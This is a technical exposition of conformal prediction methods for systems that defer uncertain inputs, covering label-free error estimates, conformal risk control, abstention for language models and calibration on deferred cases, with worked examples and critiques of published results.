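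### Estimating the error without labels

The formula contains two probabilities that nobody knows in advance, but a batch of predictions provides estimates of both. If n inputs produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the single-label error as

(nα − e) / s.

In the worked example, the error rate among single-label answers is (100 − 40) / 900, or 6.7%. The calculation doesn't require true labels for the new inputs, so a team can repeat it for every α and compare settings before checking any answers.

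Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrated the approach on three public datasets, using a different kind of conformal predictor for each:

- **Chemicals (1,055 examples).** A nearest-neighbour method started from 100 training examples and predicted 200 others. They repeated this 100 times.
- **Emails, spam or not (4,601 examples).** A random forest used 500 training and 500 calibration examples to predict 100 others, over 1,000 repetitions.
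- **California housing (20,640 examples).** The system learned the true labels one batch at a time, over ten batches. Its training set grew from 200 examples by 100 per batch, while the calibration set stayed at 300.

The estimates were noisy at large α, where many sets are empty and the denominator, the number of single-label answers, is small. The estimate is negative whenever a batch contains more than nα empty sets.

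Their conclusion calls the estimate unbiased for every α, which is not quite right. The estimate is a ratio with a random denominator, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. For independent inputs and a true miss rate of exactly α, the size of the bias is easy to work out. Let q be the share of deferred inputs with empty sets. Then

bias = (α − q) × ( E[n/s] − 1/P(single) ).

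The second factor is positive unless the batch is so small that it may contain no single-label sets, so the estimate is on average too high when q is below α and too low when q is above it. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is usually tiny. For 100 inputs with the mix in the worked example, the estimate is too low by about 0.04 percentage points. With the preterm-birth system's answer rate of 27.3% and no empty sets, it would be too high by about one percentage point when the true error rate is 37%.

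A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes nα misses without observing any. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of a system's true coverage is about 1.3 percentage points. At an answer rate of 90%, that becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the estimate, and a larger batch does not reduce it. The estimate can also mislead when a batch contains unusually many strange inputs. If they receive empty sets, e rises and the estimated error falls, although the remaining answers may be no better than before.

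Zwart therefore recommends a second labelled sample, separate from the calibration set, in which the team counts the wrong single-label answers. Ordinary binomial confidence intervals then apply. When there are too few labels for a second sample, Zwart leaves out each calibration case in turn, recomputes the threshold and checks the omitted case's prediction set. In the Tox21 test above, this leave-one-out method estimated that 8.5% of all sets were wrong single-label sets, compared with 8.1% in the separate sample, but the method carries no guarantee.

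The label-free estimate also works separately for groups that can be identified from the input, such as men and women, if each group has its own calibration cases. It doesn't work separately for each true class, because counting the empty sets in each class requires the labels.

### Earlier formulas

Earlier work had used several formulas for the single-label error, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues wrote their paper partly to settle the disagreement. Linusson and colleagues had published essentially the right formula in 2016. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues used it again in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*, which is about predicting whether a physical system under digital control can reach an unsafe state. Both papers applied the formula with a fixed calibration set and no correction, so it was only approximately right, and only for large calibration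 sets.

Johansson and colleagues used a different formula, for a system that answers every input whose confidence (one minus its second-largest p-value) is at least λ. If m of n inputs qualify, they put the expected error rate at n(1 − λ) / m. With α = 1 − λ, only inputs with single-label or empty sets qualify. Empty sets are included because the rule places no condition on the largest p-value. In the worked example the system would answer 940 inputs, and the formula gives 100/940, or 10.6%. This is an upper limit because it counts every empty set as an error, although the top label may be right for some of those inputs.

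In the experiments by Johansson and colleagues, the two formulas nearly always agree. They used one minus the probability as the score on ten two-class datasets, and rejected between 10% and 90% of the inputs. An input is rejected when its set holds both labels, and with that score and a single threshold, no set can be empty if any set holds both labels. This explains why their estimates could match the true accuracy almost perfectly in the examples they plotted. In the same plots, the raw probabilities of the decision trees and random forests overstated accuracy.

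### Error-reject curves

An error-reject curve plots the error among accepted inputs against the share of inputs deferred (the reject rate), with one point for each α. As α rises from zero, second labels drop out of the prediction sets and the reject rate falls. Eventually empty sets become common and the reject rate rises again, so two values of α can give the same reject rate.

*No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) reports this reversal in a system that passes cases to human experts. When the score was one minus the label's probability, the experts' workload fell at first but rose again at large α, because empty sets triggered deferral. With cumulative-probability scores, the workload kept falling as α increased.

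Two values of α can give the same reject rate but different error rates among single-label answers. Suppose 60% of sets hold one label in both cases. At α = 0.05, with the other 40% holding two labels, the error rate is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. At α = 0.55, with the other 40% empty, it is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60, or 25%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found this pattern in the chemicals data and recommend the smaller α, which had the lower error rate there. The smaller α isn't guaranteed to have the lower error rate in other data. If the same 40% of sets were already empty at α = 0.42, the error rate would be (0.42 − 0.40)/0.60, or 3.3%, so it is safer to compare the error rates at both values.

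For a two-class system that scores each label as one minus its probability and uses a single threshold, the choice makes almost no difference. Pairs of thresholds such as 0.70 and 0.30 accept the same inputs, so the curve retraces its path.

In the chemicals experiment, the reject rate also could not go below about 60%, probably because the distance-based score ignored how close the other class was. A chemical close to both classes has two large p-values, and one far from both has two small ones. In either case, few values of α fall between the two p-values and give a single label. If the score were one minus the probability, a threshold of 0.5 would give virtually every input a single label, and the reject rate would be near zero. The 60% floor therefore does not show that the chemicals were too hard to classify.

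### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a set can hold several labels and still miss the true one. The formula needs another term:

error among single-label answers = (α − P(empty) − P(several labels, all wrong)) / P(single).

Suppose a ten-class system with α = 0.10 returns 40 empty sets, 700 single-label sets and 260 multi-label sets, and 26 of the multi-label sets miss. The single-label error is (100 − 40 − 26)/700, or 4.9%. The two-class formula would give 8.6%, which is still a valid upper limit. Set sizes alone no longer determine the error, so someone has to check the multi-label sets against true labels.

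Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest training a separate two-class model for each class to decide whether an input belongs to it. García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas (2024), in *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction*, instead extend the earlier conformal work to estimate accuracy or recall (the share of a class's members that the system identifies) at a chosen rejection rate. They report that their estimates on six datasets were more reliable than those of ordinary probabilistic classifiers, calibrated or not.

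### Optimising for single-label sets

Most conformal methods for classification aim for a small average set size. This is a poor goal for a system that defers every multi-label set, because a set of two labels costs it as much as a set of ten. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, start from a different objective. Subject to the coverage target, they minimise

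P(more than one label) + λ × (average set size).

The weight λ controls the tradeoff. As λ grows, the method approaches Sadinle and colleagues' sets, which contain every label above a minimum probability. At λ = 0, each set holds either the top label alone or every label. Once a set has a second label, further labels add no penalty, so the method includes them all to maximize coverage.

For values of λ in between, the method skips some set sizes. Suppose the label probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and λ = 0.3. The penalty is 0.3 for a set with one label, 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for two labels, and 1.9 for three. Going from one label to two adds 1.3 to the penalty and 0.3 to the probability, a ratio of 4.3. Going from one label to three adds 1.6 to the penalty and 0.5 to the probability, a ratio of 3.2. Because the second ratio is lower, the method never returns two labels for this input. Each label's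 nonconformity score is the ratio at which it enters the set. Ordinary split conformal prediction then sets the threshold, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Wang and colleagues tested the method at a 95% coverage target and averaged the results over 100 random splits of each dataset. They used separate data to choose λ at the bend in the tradeoff curve. The table lists the share of sets with more than one label, followed by the average set size.

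| Task | Minimum-probability sets | Singleton-optimised sets | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes (ResNet152) | 46.6%; 2.3 labels | 37.0%; 2.5 labels | 24.9%; 249 labels |
| Kidney cell images, 8 classes (ResNet-50) | 78.8%; 2.6 labels | 63.8%; 2.8 labels | 56.2%; 4.9 labels |
| Multiple-choice questions, 4 options (Llama 3.1 8B) | 67.5%; 2.4 labels | 58.7%; 2.5 labels | 54.4%; 2.6 labels |

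On the photographs, the singleton-optimised score raised the answer rate from about 53% to 63% and added only 0.2 labels to the average set. At λ = 0 the answer rate reached 75%, but the set for each remaining image contained all 1,000 classes and so would not have helped a person reviewing it.

The method increases the number of single-label answers without controlling their error rate. At λ = 0, a multi-label set contains every label, so it can't miss, and empty sets were negligible in these experiments. The misses are therefore all wrong single-label answers, which no person reviews, and the two-class formula applies again. It gives an error rate of about 7% for the photographs and 11% for both the cell images and the questions, although coverage was 95% throughout.

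With minimum-probability sets, some of the misses fall among the deferred inputs instead. On the photographs, Wang and colleagues grouped these sets by size and found that coverage in the worst group was 19.7 percentage points from the 95% target, which must mean about 75%, since coverage can't exceed 100%. This can't have been the single-label group, which was so large that such a shortfall would have pulled overall coverage well below 95%. A system that defers all multi-label sets would send those misses to a person, who would have to look beyond the labels in the set to find the right one.

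## Abstention rules that limit the error of accepted answers

A system that acts only on single-label sets decides what to defer by the size of the set, and its error rate follows from the mix of sets. Another design gives every input one answer and a confidence score, and answers only when the confidence passes a threshold. The threshold comes from a limit on errors, which can take two forms:

joint limit: P(system answers and is wrong) ≤ α

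conditional limit: P(answer is wrong | system answers) ≤ α

A joint limit caps the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Dividing that probability by the answer rate gives the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs and the quantity that a conditional limit caps. If a system answers 250 of 1,000 inputs, a joint limit of 5% allows 50 wrong answers, or 20% of the answers given, while a conditional limit of 5% allows about 12. The joint limit suits an operator who tracks total errors per thousand inputs, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the conditional limit. Conformal systems that answer only when the prediction set contains a single label already meet a joint limit of α, because an answer is wrong only when the set misses the true label, which happens with probability at most α.

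### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. A loss is a number for how bad an output is, with some maximum B. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never increases as λ rises. With n calibration cases, they choose the smallest λ for which

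(total calibration loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added B counts the new case as having the largest possible loss. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is at most α. If the cases are also independent, and their losses are non-negative and change at continuously distributed values of λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), so the method is only slightly conservative. A loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise gives the usual conformal threshold.

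In one test, the output was an outline of a polyp in an image of the gut, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels outside the outline. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. As with coverage, the guarantee holds only on average, and the loss exceeded 10% in some splits.

For abstention, λ is the confidence that the system requires before it answers. The loss is 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so the method applies and gives the joint limit. In the nine-case example, the model's top label is wrong once, with a confidence of 0.70. At α = 0.1, the condition (errors + 1)/10 ≤ 0.1 allows no errors, so the system must require a confidence above 0.70, the same cutoff as the conformal sets gave.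 At α = 0.2, the condition allows one error, so the system can answer everything.

This method gives every deferred input a loss of zero, whether or not the model would have been right. The other methods in this section also ignore what the model would have answered on deferred inputs, so their guarantees don't cover its error or confidence on those inputs.

### Limiting the error among answers

The conditional limit is harder to enforce because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted answers. In the nine-case example, answering every case gives one error in nine (11.1%), but requiring confidence above 0.55 removes a correct answer and leaves one error in eight (12.5%).

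*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses the conditional limit as an expected loss. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer, and α for an abstention, so the expected loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among answers is at most α. But the loss rises from 0 to α when a stricter threshold turns a correct answer into an abstention, and the original conformal risk control method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the user chose.

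Their first repair replaces each case's loss at a given λ with its largest loss at that or any stricter setting. This restores the guarantee, but it is useless for abstention because the system never answers. At the strictest setting the system abstains on everything, so every case has a repaired loss of at least α, and the allowance for the new case pushes the total above α at every setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts this with their second repair, which adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss. For abstention, this means choosing the lowest threshold for which the calibration error among answers stays within the limit at that threshold and every higher one. It can work, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without bound.

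Angelopoulos keeps a simpler rule, the lowest threshold at which the calibration error among answers is at most α, and works out how far it can miss:

P(wrong | answers) ≤ α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1).

The n calibration cases and the new case are ranked by confidence, and K is the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when any one of them is left out. With 999 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and an expected K of 10, the bound is 11.8%. K is small when the error rate passes quickly through α as the threshold changes. If the error rate stays near α over a wide range of thresholds, one case can move the threshold far and weaken the bound. Users can estimate the expected K by resampling the calibration data.

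### Selective Conformal Risk Control

A system that returns sets can also reduce its errors by adding labels to those sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines this with abstention. The method takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and a calibration set. The user chooses a minimum answer rate ξ and a limit α on the expected loss among accepted inputs. For each new input, the method either abstains or returns a prediction set.

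1. Pool the new input with the n calibration inputs, and set the first threshold so that at least a share ξ of the pool has enough confidence. Refuse the new input if it falls short.
2. Take the m calibration cases that passed and apply conformal risk control to them alone. This gives a second threshold, the minimum probability a label needs to enter the set.

Pooling treats the new input the same way as the calibration inputs. If the first threshold came only from the calibration inputs, the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new input might no longer be exchangeable. However, pooling requires the system to recompute both thresholds for every new input.

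The stated guarantee is an answer rate of at least ξ and an expected loss of at most α among accepted inputs. However, the published formula for the second step allows a total calibration loss of ⌈(m+1)α⌉ − 1, while conformal risk control allows only (m+1)α − 1, so the expected loss can exceed α by up to 1/(m+1).

A second version computes both thresholds once and reuses them. It estimates the joint loss and the answer rate separately, and requires

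joint loss + margin ≤ α × (answer rate − margin).

Dividing this by the answer rate gives a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. If the cases are independent, the limit holds with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%.

Xu, Guo and Wei tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on retinal images that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease. Both versions met their limits and performed almost identically. On the photographs, with a 10% limit and a minimum answer rate of 70%, the reusable version had an average loss of about 9.6% among accepted inputs. With 10,000 calibration images, the margins in its formula should have kept the loss below about 8%, so the experiments presumably used smaller margins.

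Accepted photographs received an average of about 2.45 labels, so a system that acts only on single labels would have had to defer some of them too. Users can search for a first threshold that gives smaller sets, but Xu, Guo and Wei warn that their main guarantee does not apply to the result. They leave rejected inputs to human review or a more specialised model.

### Language models that can answer "I don't know"

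A language model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of labels from which to build a prediction set. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced a conformal method that outputs either one answer or "I don't know". In their experiments, the model gives its most likely answer and then generates ten more with some randomness. The model itself judges how many of the ten agree with the first, and this count is used as the confidence score. Conformal risk control sets the score below which the model abstains.

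The method from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits the joint probability that a model answers and is wrong. They note that dividing the loss by the answer rate would break the condition that the loss never rises with the threshold. They tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA, which has short factual answers, and on Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long. It kept wrong answers within the limit on both datasets. On the long answers, it abstained less when it used agreement between answers than when it used word probabilities.

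A person or a program must also judge whether each free-text answer is correct. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand for each dataset. A simple word-overlap measure misjudged none of the TriviaQA answers but 13 of the Temporal Sequences answers, so they used the language model to grade the second dataset, where it misjudged four. They allow for a true error rate up to five percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as the limit itself for a user who wants at most 5% error.

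Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to the joint limit, arguing that users can see whether the model answered and so need to know how often its answers are right. Setting a tighter joint limit based on the observed answer rate partly addresses this objection. To get 5% error among answers when the model answers 25% of questions, the joint limit should be 1.25%, which requires at least 79 calibration questions. But tightening the limit lowers the answer rate, so finding the right value may take several attempts.

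Their own method starts from the answer rate. The user asks for a share 1 − α of questions to be answered, and the threshold is the matching quantile of the calibration questions' uncertainty scores. If new questions are exchangeable with these and no two scores are equal, the answer rate is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). This is the participation guarantee, and it needs no correct answers. The conditional-correctness guarantee follows from Bayes' rule:

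P(correct | answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) × c/n.

Here c is the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those that fall below the uncertainty threshold. Suppose the model is right on 600 of 999 calibration questions and the user wants half answered. If 450 of the 500 questions below the threshold have correct answers, the bound is 89.8%, just under the observed 90%. However, the bound uses c/n as the model's true accuracy, and with 999 questions that estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The bound is therefore a good estimate for any one calibration set, but not a firm guarantee.

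The "geometry" in the title refers to the uncertainty score. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, which changes from layer to layer. The score measures how far the vector turns, how closely its direction matches the one typical of correct answers, and how much of it comes from the parts of the network thought to store facts. A separate trained model combines these measurements with the language model's own probabilities. Building the score requires labelled data. Xu, Chen and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for this and split the rest between calibration and testing.

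The comparison covered six datasets of questions and reasoning problems. With the small model Gemma-3-4B, the chance that a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a correct one was 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. A standard score based on word probabilities achieved 0.53 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measured conditional correctness averaged 75.0%, the highest of the methods tested, but one answer in four was still wrong. The user controls only the answer rate and cannot set a limit on the error rate.

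All these methods need labelled questions from the same population as the new ones. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops both requirements. The system adjusts its threshold after every question, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gave, with no feedback on those it withheld. The loss for each threshold combines a penalty for abstaining with the values of 1, 0 and α described above. Each reaction gives information about many thresholds, because every threshold at or below the model's confidence would have produced the same answer. After T questions, the number of wrong answers exceeds α times the number of answers by at most a multiple of √T, even if an opponent picks the questions. The error rate therefore approaches the limit if the system keeps answering a steady share of questions, but it can be much higher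 at first.

### Answers that were never sampled

A set built from a model's sampled answers cannot contain a correct answer that the model never gave. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) therefore adds an entry that means "none of the sampled answers". The system asks each question ten times, groups identical answers and ranks them by frequency, with the extra entry last. The nonconformity score is the rank of the first acceptable answer, or the rank of the extra entry if no acceptable answer appeared. The usual conformal threshold M then sets the number of entries in the set.

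If the model answers B seven times and C three times, the ranking is B, C, "none of these". With M = 2 the set contains B and C, and with M = 3 it also contains the "none of these" warning. The coverage-or-abstain guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains an acceptable answer or, if no sampled answer was acceptable, the warning. This limits silent misses, where the set contains neither.

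Mouzouni tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks with a target of 90%. With a threshold of 1, coverage was 95.6% on grade-school mathematics and 97.6% on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions. GPT-4.1 graded its own TruthfulQA answers, so the 97.6% depends on its own grading. On programming, film recommendation and general-knowledge questions, the threshold was 2 and coverage was only 71% to 84%, but counting the warnings raised it to between 96% and 98%.

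However, the warning is a poor deferral rule. If all ten answers are B, the ranking is B, then "none of these", and a threshold of 2 includes the warning. If the answers are split between B and C, "none of these" ranks third and the same threshold leaves it out. The warning appeared on 72% to 90% of questions in those three benchmarks, and these were the questions on which the model was most consistent. A system that deferred them would keep only the questions on which the model gave conflicting answers. A system that accepted only single answers without a warning would answer nothing, since every set had two entries. Mouzouni advises against reading the warning as a sign that a particular question is hard.

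### When the score ranks errors badly

A system can meet a joint error limit even if its confidence score is useless. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of inputs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. At any threshold, 20% of the accepted answers are then wrong. The system can still meet a joint limit of 5%, which caps wrong answers as a share of all inputs, by answering a quarter of the inputs, since 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. A conditional limit of 5% caps the error rate among accepted answers, so the system could meet it only by answering nothing.

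Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, compared scores for deciding which questions Qwen3-4B, a small open model, should answer on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The conditional error limit was 10%. With a score based on the probability of the chosen option, the model answered 84.9% of questions and was wrong on 7.0% of those. With a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether the model is right, it answered only 5.0% and was wrong on 1.3% of those. Both scores kept average error below the limit, but the system using the probe would have sent nearly every question to a person.

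Scores based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's possible answers are, fail when the model is consistently wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had zero entropy, including both correct and wrong ones. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so the errors among them limit how far the error rate can fall. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful answer rate.

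Phillips and colleagues chose the most permissive threshold that met the target error rate on the calibration data, with no conformal correction. When the target was strict, the actual error rate was well above it. A method with a valid conditional guarantee would have answered little or nothing at those targets. Part of the reported gap between target and actual error may come from their scoring, which gives a system that answers nothing the error rate of one that answers everything.

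Phillips and colleagues reduced the problem by combining entropy with a probe trained on the model's internal representation of the question. The two signals were only moderately correlated, and neither was better for every model. Combining them usually improved both the ranking of errors and the match between target and actual error, but it did not reliably improve that match for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. A probe failed in Salem and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that adding one does not always help, so each score needs testing on the task it will be used for. Both groups used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently.

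### Limits for each group

Like a coverage target, a limit on overall error can be met even when the error in one group exceeds it, and it can be broken when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Error among Qwen3-4B's answers exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, but in none when each difficulty level had its own threshold. The same score was used to define difficulty and set the thresholds, which might have exaggerated the effect. When difficulty was defined by another model's score, error still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with the single threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

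Salem and colleagues compare 100 candidates and choose a single threshold, the most permissive one whose upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers is at most 10%. They call this conformal risk control, but the original method of that name limits an average loss and uses no confidence bound. At 95% confidence, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted calibration questions to meet the 10% limit, even if none of the answers is wrong.

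Even when the mix did not change, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method guarantees at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact confidence bound is valid at any sample size. The search over 100 candidate thresholds is a more likely cause. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that when the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, the method must divide the permitted chance of failure among the candidates. Chance variation in the test error would also have contributed, because the error was measured on about 500 answered questions or fewer.

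The full method has one threshold for each group and another for all questions together, and divides the permitted chance of failure among them. A question that fails its group's threshold can still pass a broader one, which Salem and colleagues calibrate on the questions that the narrower thresholds left unanswered. The table compares the full method with the single threshold on ARC Challenge, with no change in the mix of questions.

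| Model | Single threshold: answer rate; error among answers | Group thresholds: answer rate; error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9%; 7.0% | 47.8%; 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5%; 6.7% | 47.5%; 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4%; 5.4% | 8.4%; 2.5% |

The error rates were far below the permitted 10%, so the group thresholds deferred many questions that the models could have answered within the limit. Qwen3-4B's answer rate dropped by 37 percentage points. Dividing the chance of failure among the groups accounts for about 11 of those points, and calibrating the broader thresholds on the harder, leftover questions accounts for most of the rest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten answer options, these models answered almost no questions at a 10% error limit.

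The guarantee for each group is also narrower than it looks, because the error limit applies to the questions that each threshold accepts. If a hard question passes only the broadest threshold, its error is averaged with those of all the questions accepted there, including easier ones. The error rate over all answered hard questions could therefore exceed 10% even when every threshold meets its limit.

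## Calibration on deferred inputs

When a system defers a case to a person, that person may see both the prediction set and the model's confidence in its top label. Prediction sets are reliable if they contain the true label often enough, and confidence is reliable if it matches how often the top label is right. Across deferred cases, either one can be reliable when the other is not.

Coverage is zero on empty sets by definition, and in a two-class problem coverage among all deferred inputs depends only on the share of sets that are empty. It was 60% in the earlier example. The model still gives every deferred input a top label and a probability, which can be accurate. A probability of 0.55 shown with a tumour's empty set is useful to a doctor if the model is right on 55% of such tumours.

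Recalibrating a model's confidence can leave its prediction sets unchanged. Conformal prediction compares the ranks of scores, so if an adjustment to the probabilities keeps all the scores in the same order, every set stays the same once the threshold is recomputed. Empty sets stay empty, but the confidence reported with them is better calibrated.

### When calibration carries over

Let C be the model's confidence in its top label, and suppose that the model is calibrated at every level:

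P(right | C = c) = c for every c.

Suppose also that deferral depends on C alone, as it does when the system defers every input below a threshold. Among the inputs with confidence c, the system then defers either all or none. If it defers all of them, the deferred inputs at that level are exactly the inputs that were there before, so

P(right | C = c, deferred) = P(right | C = c) = c.

The same argument applies to the levels that the system accepts, so calibration holds on both sides of the threshold. Averaging over the deferred levels gives

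P(right | deferred) = average confidence among deferred inputs.

A model that is calibrated on deferred inputs can still have a high error rate on them, but its confidence accurately reflects that rate. If its average confidence on these inputs is 0.60, its top label is wrong on 40% of them.

A two-class conformal system meets the condition on deferral if it scores each label by one minus its probability and uses a single threshold, because it then accepts exactly the inputs whose top probability is above a cutoff.

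With three classes, a model whose top label is calibrated over all inputs may not be calibrated on the deferred ones. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 0.40 to enter the set. An input with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 gets two labels and goes to a person, while one with 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 gets a single label and stays with the system. Both have a confidence of 0.45, but the model may be right more often on one kind of input than on the other. Calibration does carry over to the deferred inputs under a much stronger condition, which is that the whole list of probabilities is calibrated. This means that among inputs with the same list, each label is true as often as its listed probability.

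### Deferral based on other features

Suppose a model gives 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 800 of them. It is right on 70% of the 500 scans from an old scanner and 90% of the 500 from a new one. The model is calibrated over all the scans, but if the hospital defers everything from the old scanner, the model's confidence is 0.10 too high on the deferred scans and 0.10 too low on the accepted ones. Deferral based on distance from the training data can have the same effect, because it separates inputs that have the same confidence.

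At each confidence level, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of the gaps on the two sides. The size of an average is never greater than the average size, so the expected calibration errors (ECE) satisfy

ECE overall ≤ P(accepted) × ECE on accepted + P(deferred) × ECE on deferred.

A deferral rule only redistributes miscalibration between the accepted and deferred inputs, so if the accepted inputs are better calibrated than the full set, the deferred inputs must be worse calibrated than the full set.

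This limits how much a well-known method can help the person who receives the deferred cases. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) proposed that a system should abstain when its confidence is likely to be inaccurate, even if it is high. They call a system selectively calibrated if, among accepted inputs with a given confidence, the predicted event happens as often as that confidence implies.

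In one illustration, a model's probabilities are exact for inputs with a certain yes-or-no feature and too low by a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose the rest make up 20% of inputs and the fixed amount is 0.2, capped so that no true probability exceeds 1. If the stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overall calibration error is 0.036. If the model defers exactly the affected inputs, the error is zero on the accepted inputs and 0.18 on the deferred ones.

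Real data have no such feature, so Fisch and colleagues trained a small network to choose which inputs to accept. The network used the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual each input was. They trained it on artificially altered data to prepare it for new conditions, then tested it on corrupted photographs and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Averaged over answer rates, calibration error on accepted inputs was 18% to 25% lower than with common rules such as deferring the inputs on which the model was least confident. Deferring by two standard measures of unusualness, one-class SVM and isolation forest scores, sometimes made calibration worse on the accepted inputs than on the full test set.

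These measurements cover only accepted inputs. Fisch and colleagues averaged squared gaps, for which the same inequality holds. So wherever their method accepted inputs that were better calibrated than the full test set, the inputs it deferred must have been worse calibrated than that set.

The lung scan results also show why such a rule might still be useful. Most patients do not develop cancer, so the model's confidence is highest for the healthy ones. A rule based on confidence accepted mainly low-risk patients and deferred a disproportionate share of those who went on to develop cancer. The trained network deferred fewer of these patients, so doctors received calibrated risks for a more representative group.

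### A gap that shrinks without any improvement

Even when deferral depends on confidence alone, a miscalibrated model can give a misleading picture. Suppose a model processes 1,000 inputs at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Inputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 95% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.20 |

If the system defers only the last group, the gap on deferred inputs is 0.20. If it defers the last two, the 300 deferred inputs have an average confidence of 0.683 and an accuracy of 55%, so the gap is 0.133. Measured calibration on deferred inputs improves by a third only because the system now also defers 200 inputs with a smaller gap. The model and the gap in each group are unchanged. Deferring everything would reduce the overall gap to 0.04.

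The overstatement has doubled, from 20 right answers to 40. In the first case, the model's confidence implies 55 right answers among the deferred inputs, but 35 are right. In the second, it implies 205, but 165 are right.

To tell whether a model has improved, a team should compare the gap between confidence and accuracy at the same confidence levels, along with the number of inputs at each. A single average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model is right on 30 of 100 inputs at 50% confidence and on 80 of 100 at 60% confidence, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 55%, even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second.

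### Measurements on abstained answers

Few experiments measure calibration on the inputs a system refuses. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) did so in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, testing nine open language models on mathematics and general questions in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They ranked the questions by confidence, let the system abstain on the lowest 5% to 90%, and compared average confidence with accuracy among both abstained and answered questions. In both groups, confidence stayed much closer to accuracy with their method than with word probabilities or the confidence the models stated in words.

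Calibration doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records whether the answers agree. Two answers are too few to estimate how often the model would repeat its answer to a single question, but the share of agreements among questions with similar scores estimates this rate. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, converts each score into an estimate of the rate. After calibration, the model answers each new question only once.

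Applying the conversion directly to word probabilities reduced average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one hardly changed, from 0.655 to 0.647, so the system would have deferred nearly the same questions. The version in the abstention test learned a new score from the model's internal state before the conversion. Its ECE was slightly higher, at about 0.08, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones more often.

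The theoretical guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. If a model repeats the same wrong answer, that answer gets a high confidence and is accepted. This weakness should therefore do more harm among accepted answers than among deferred inputs.

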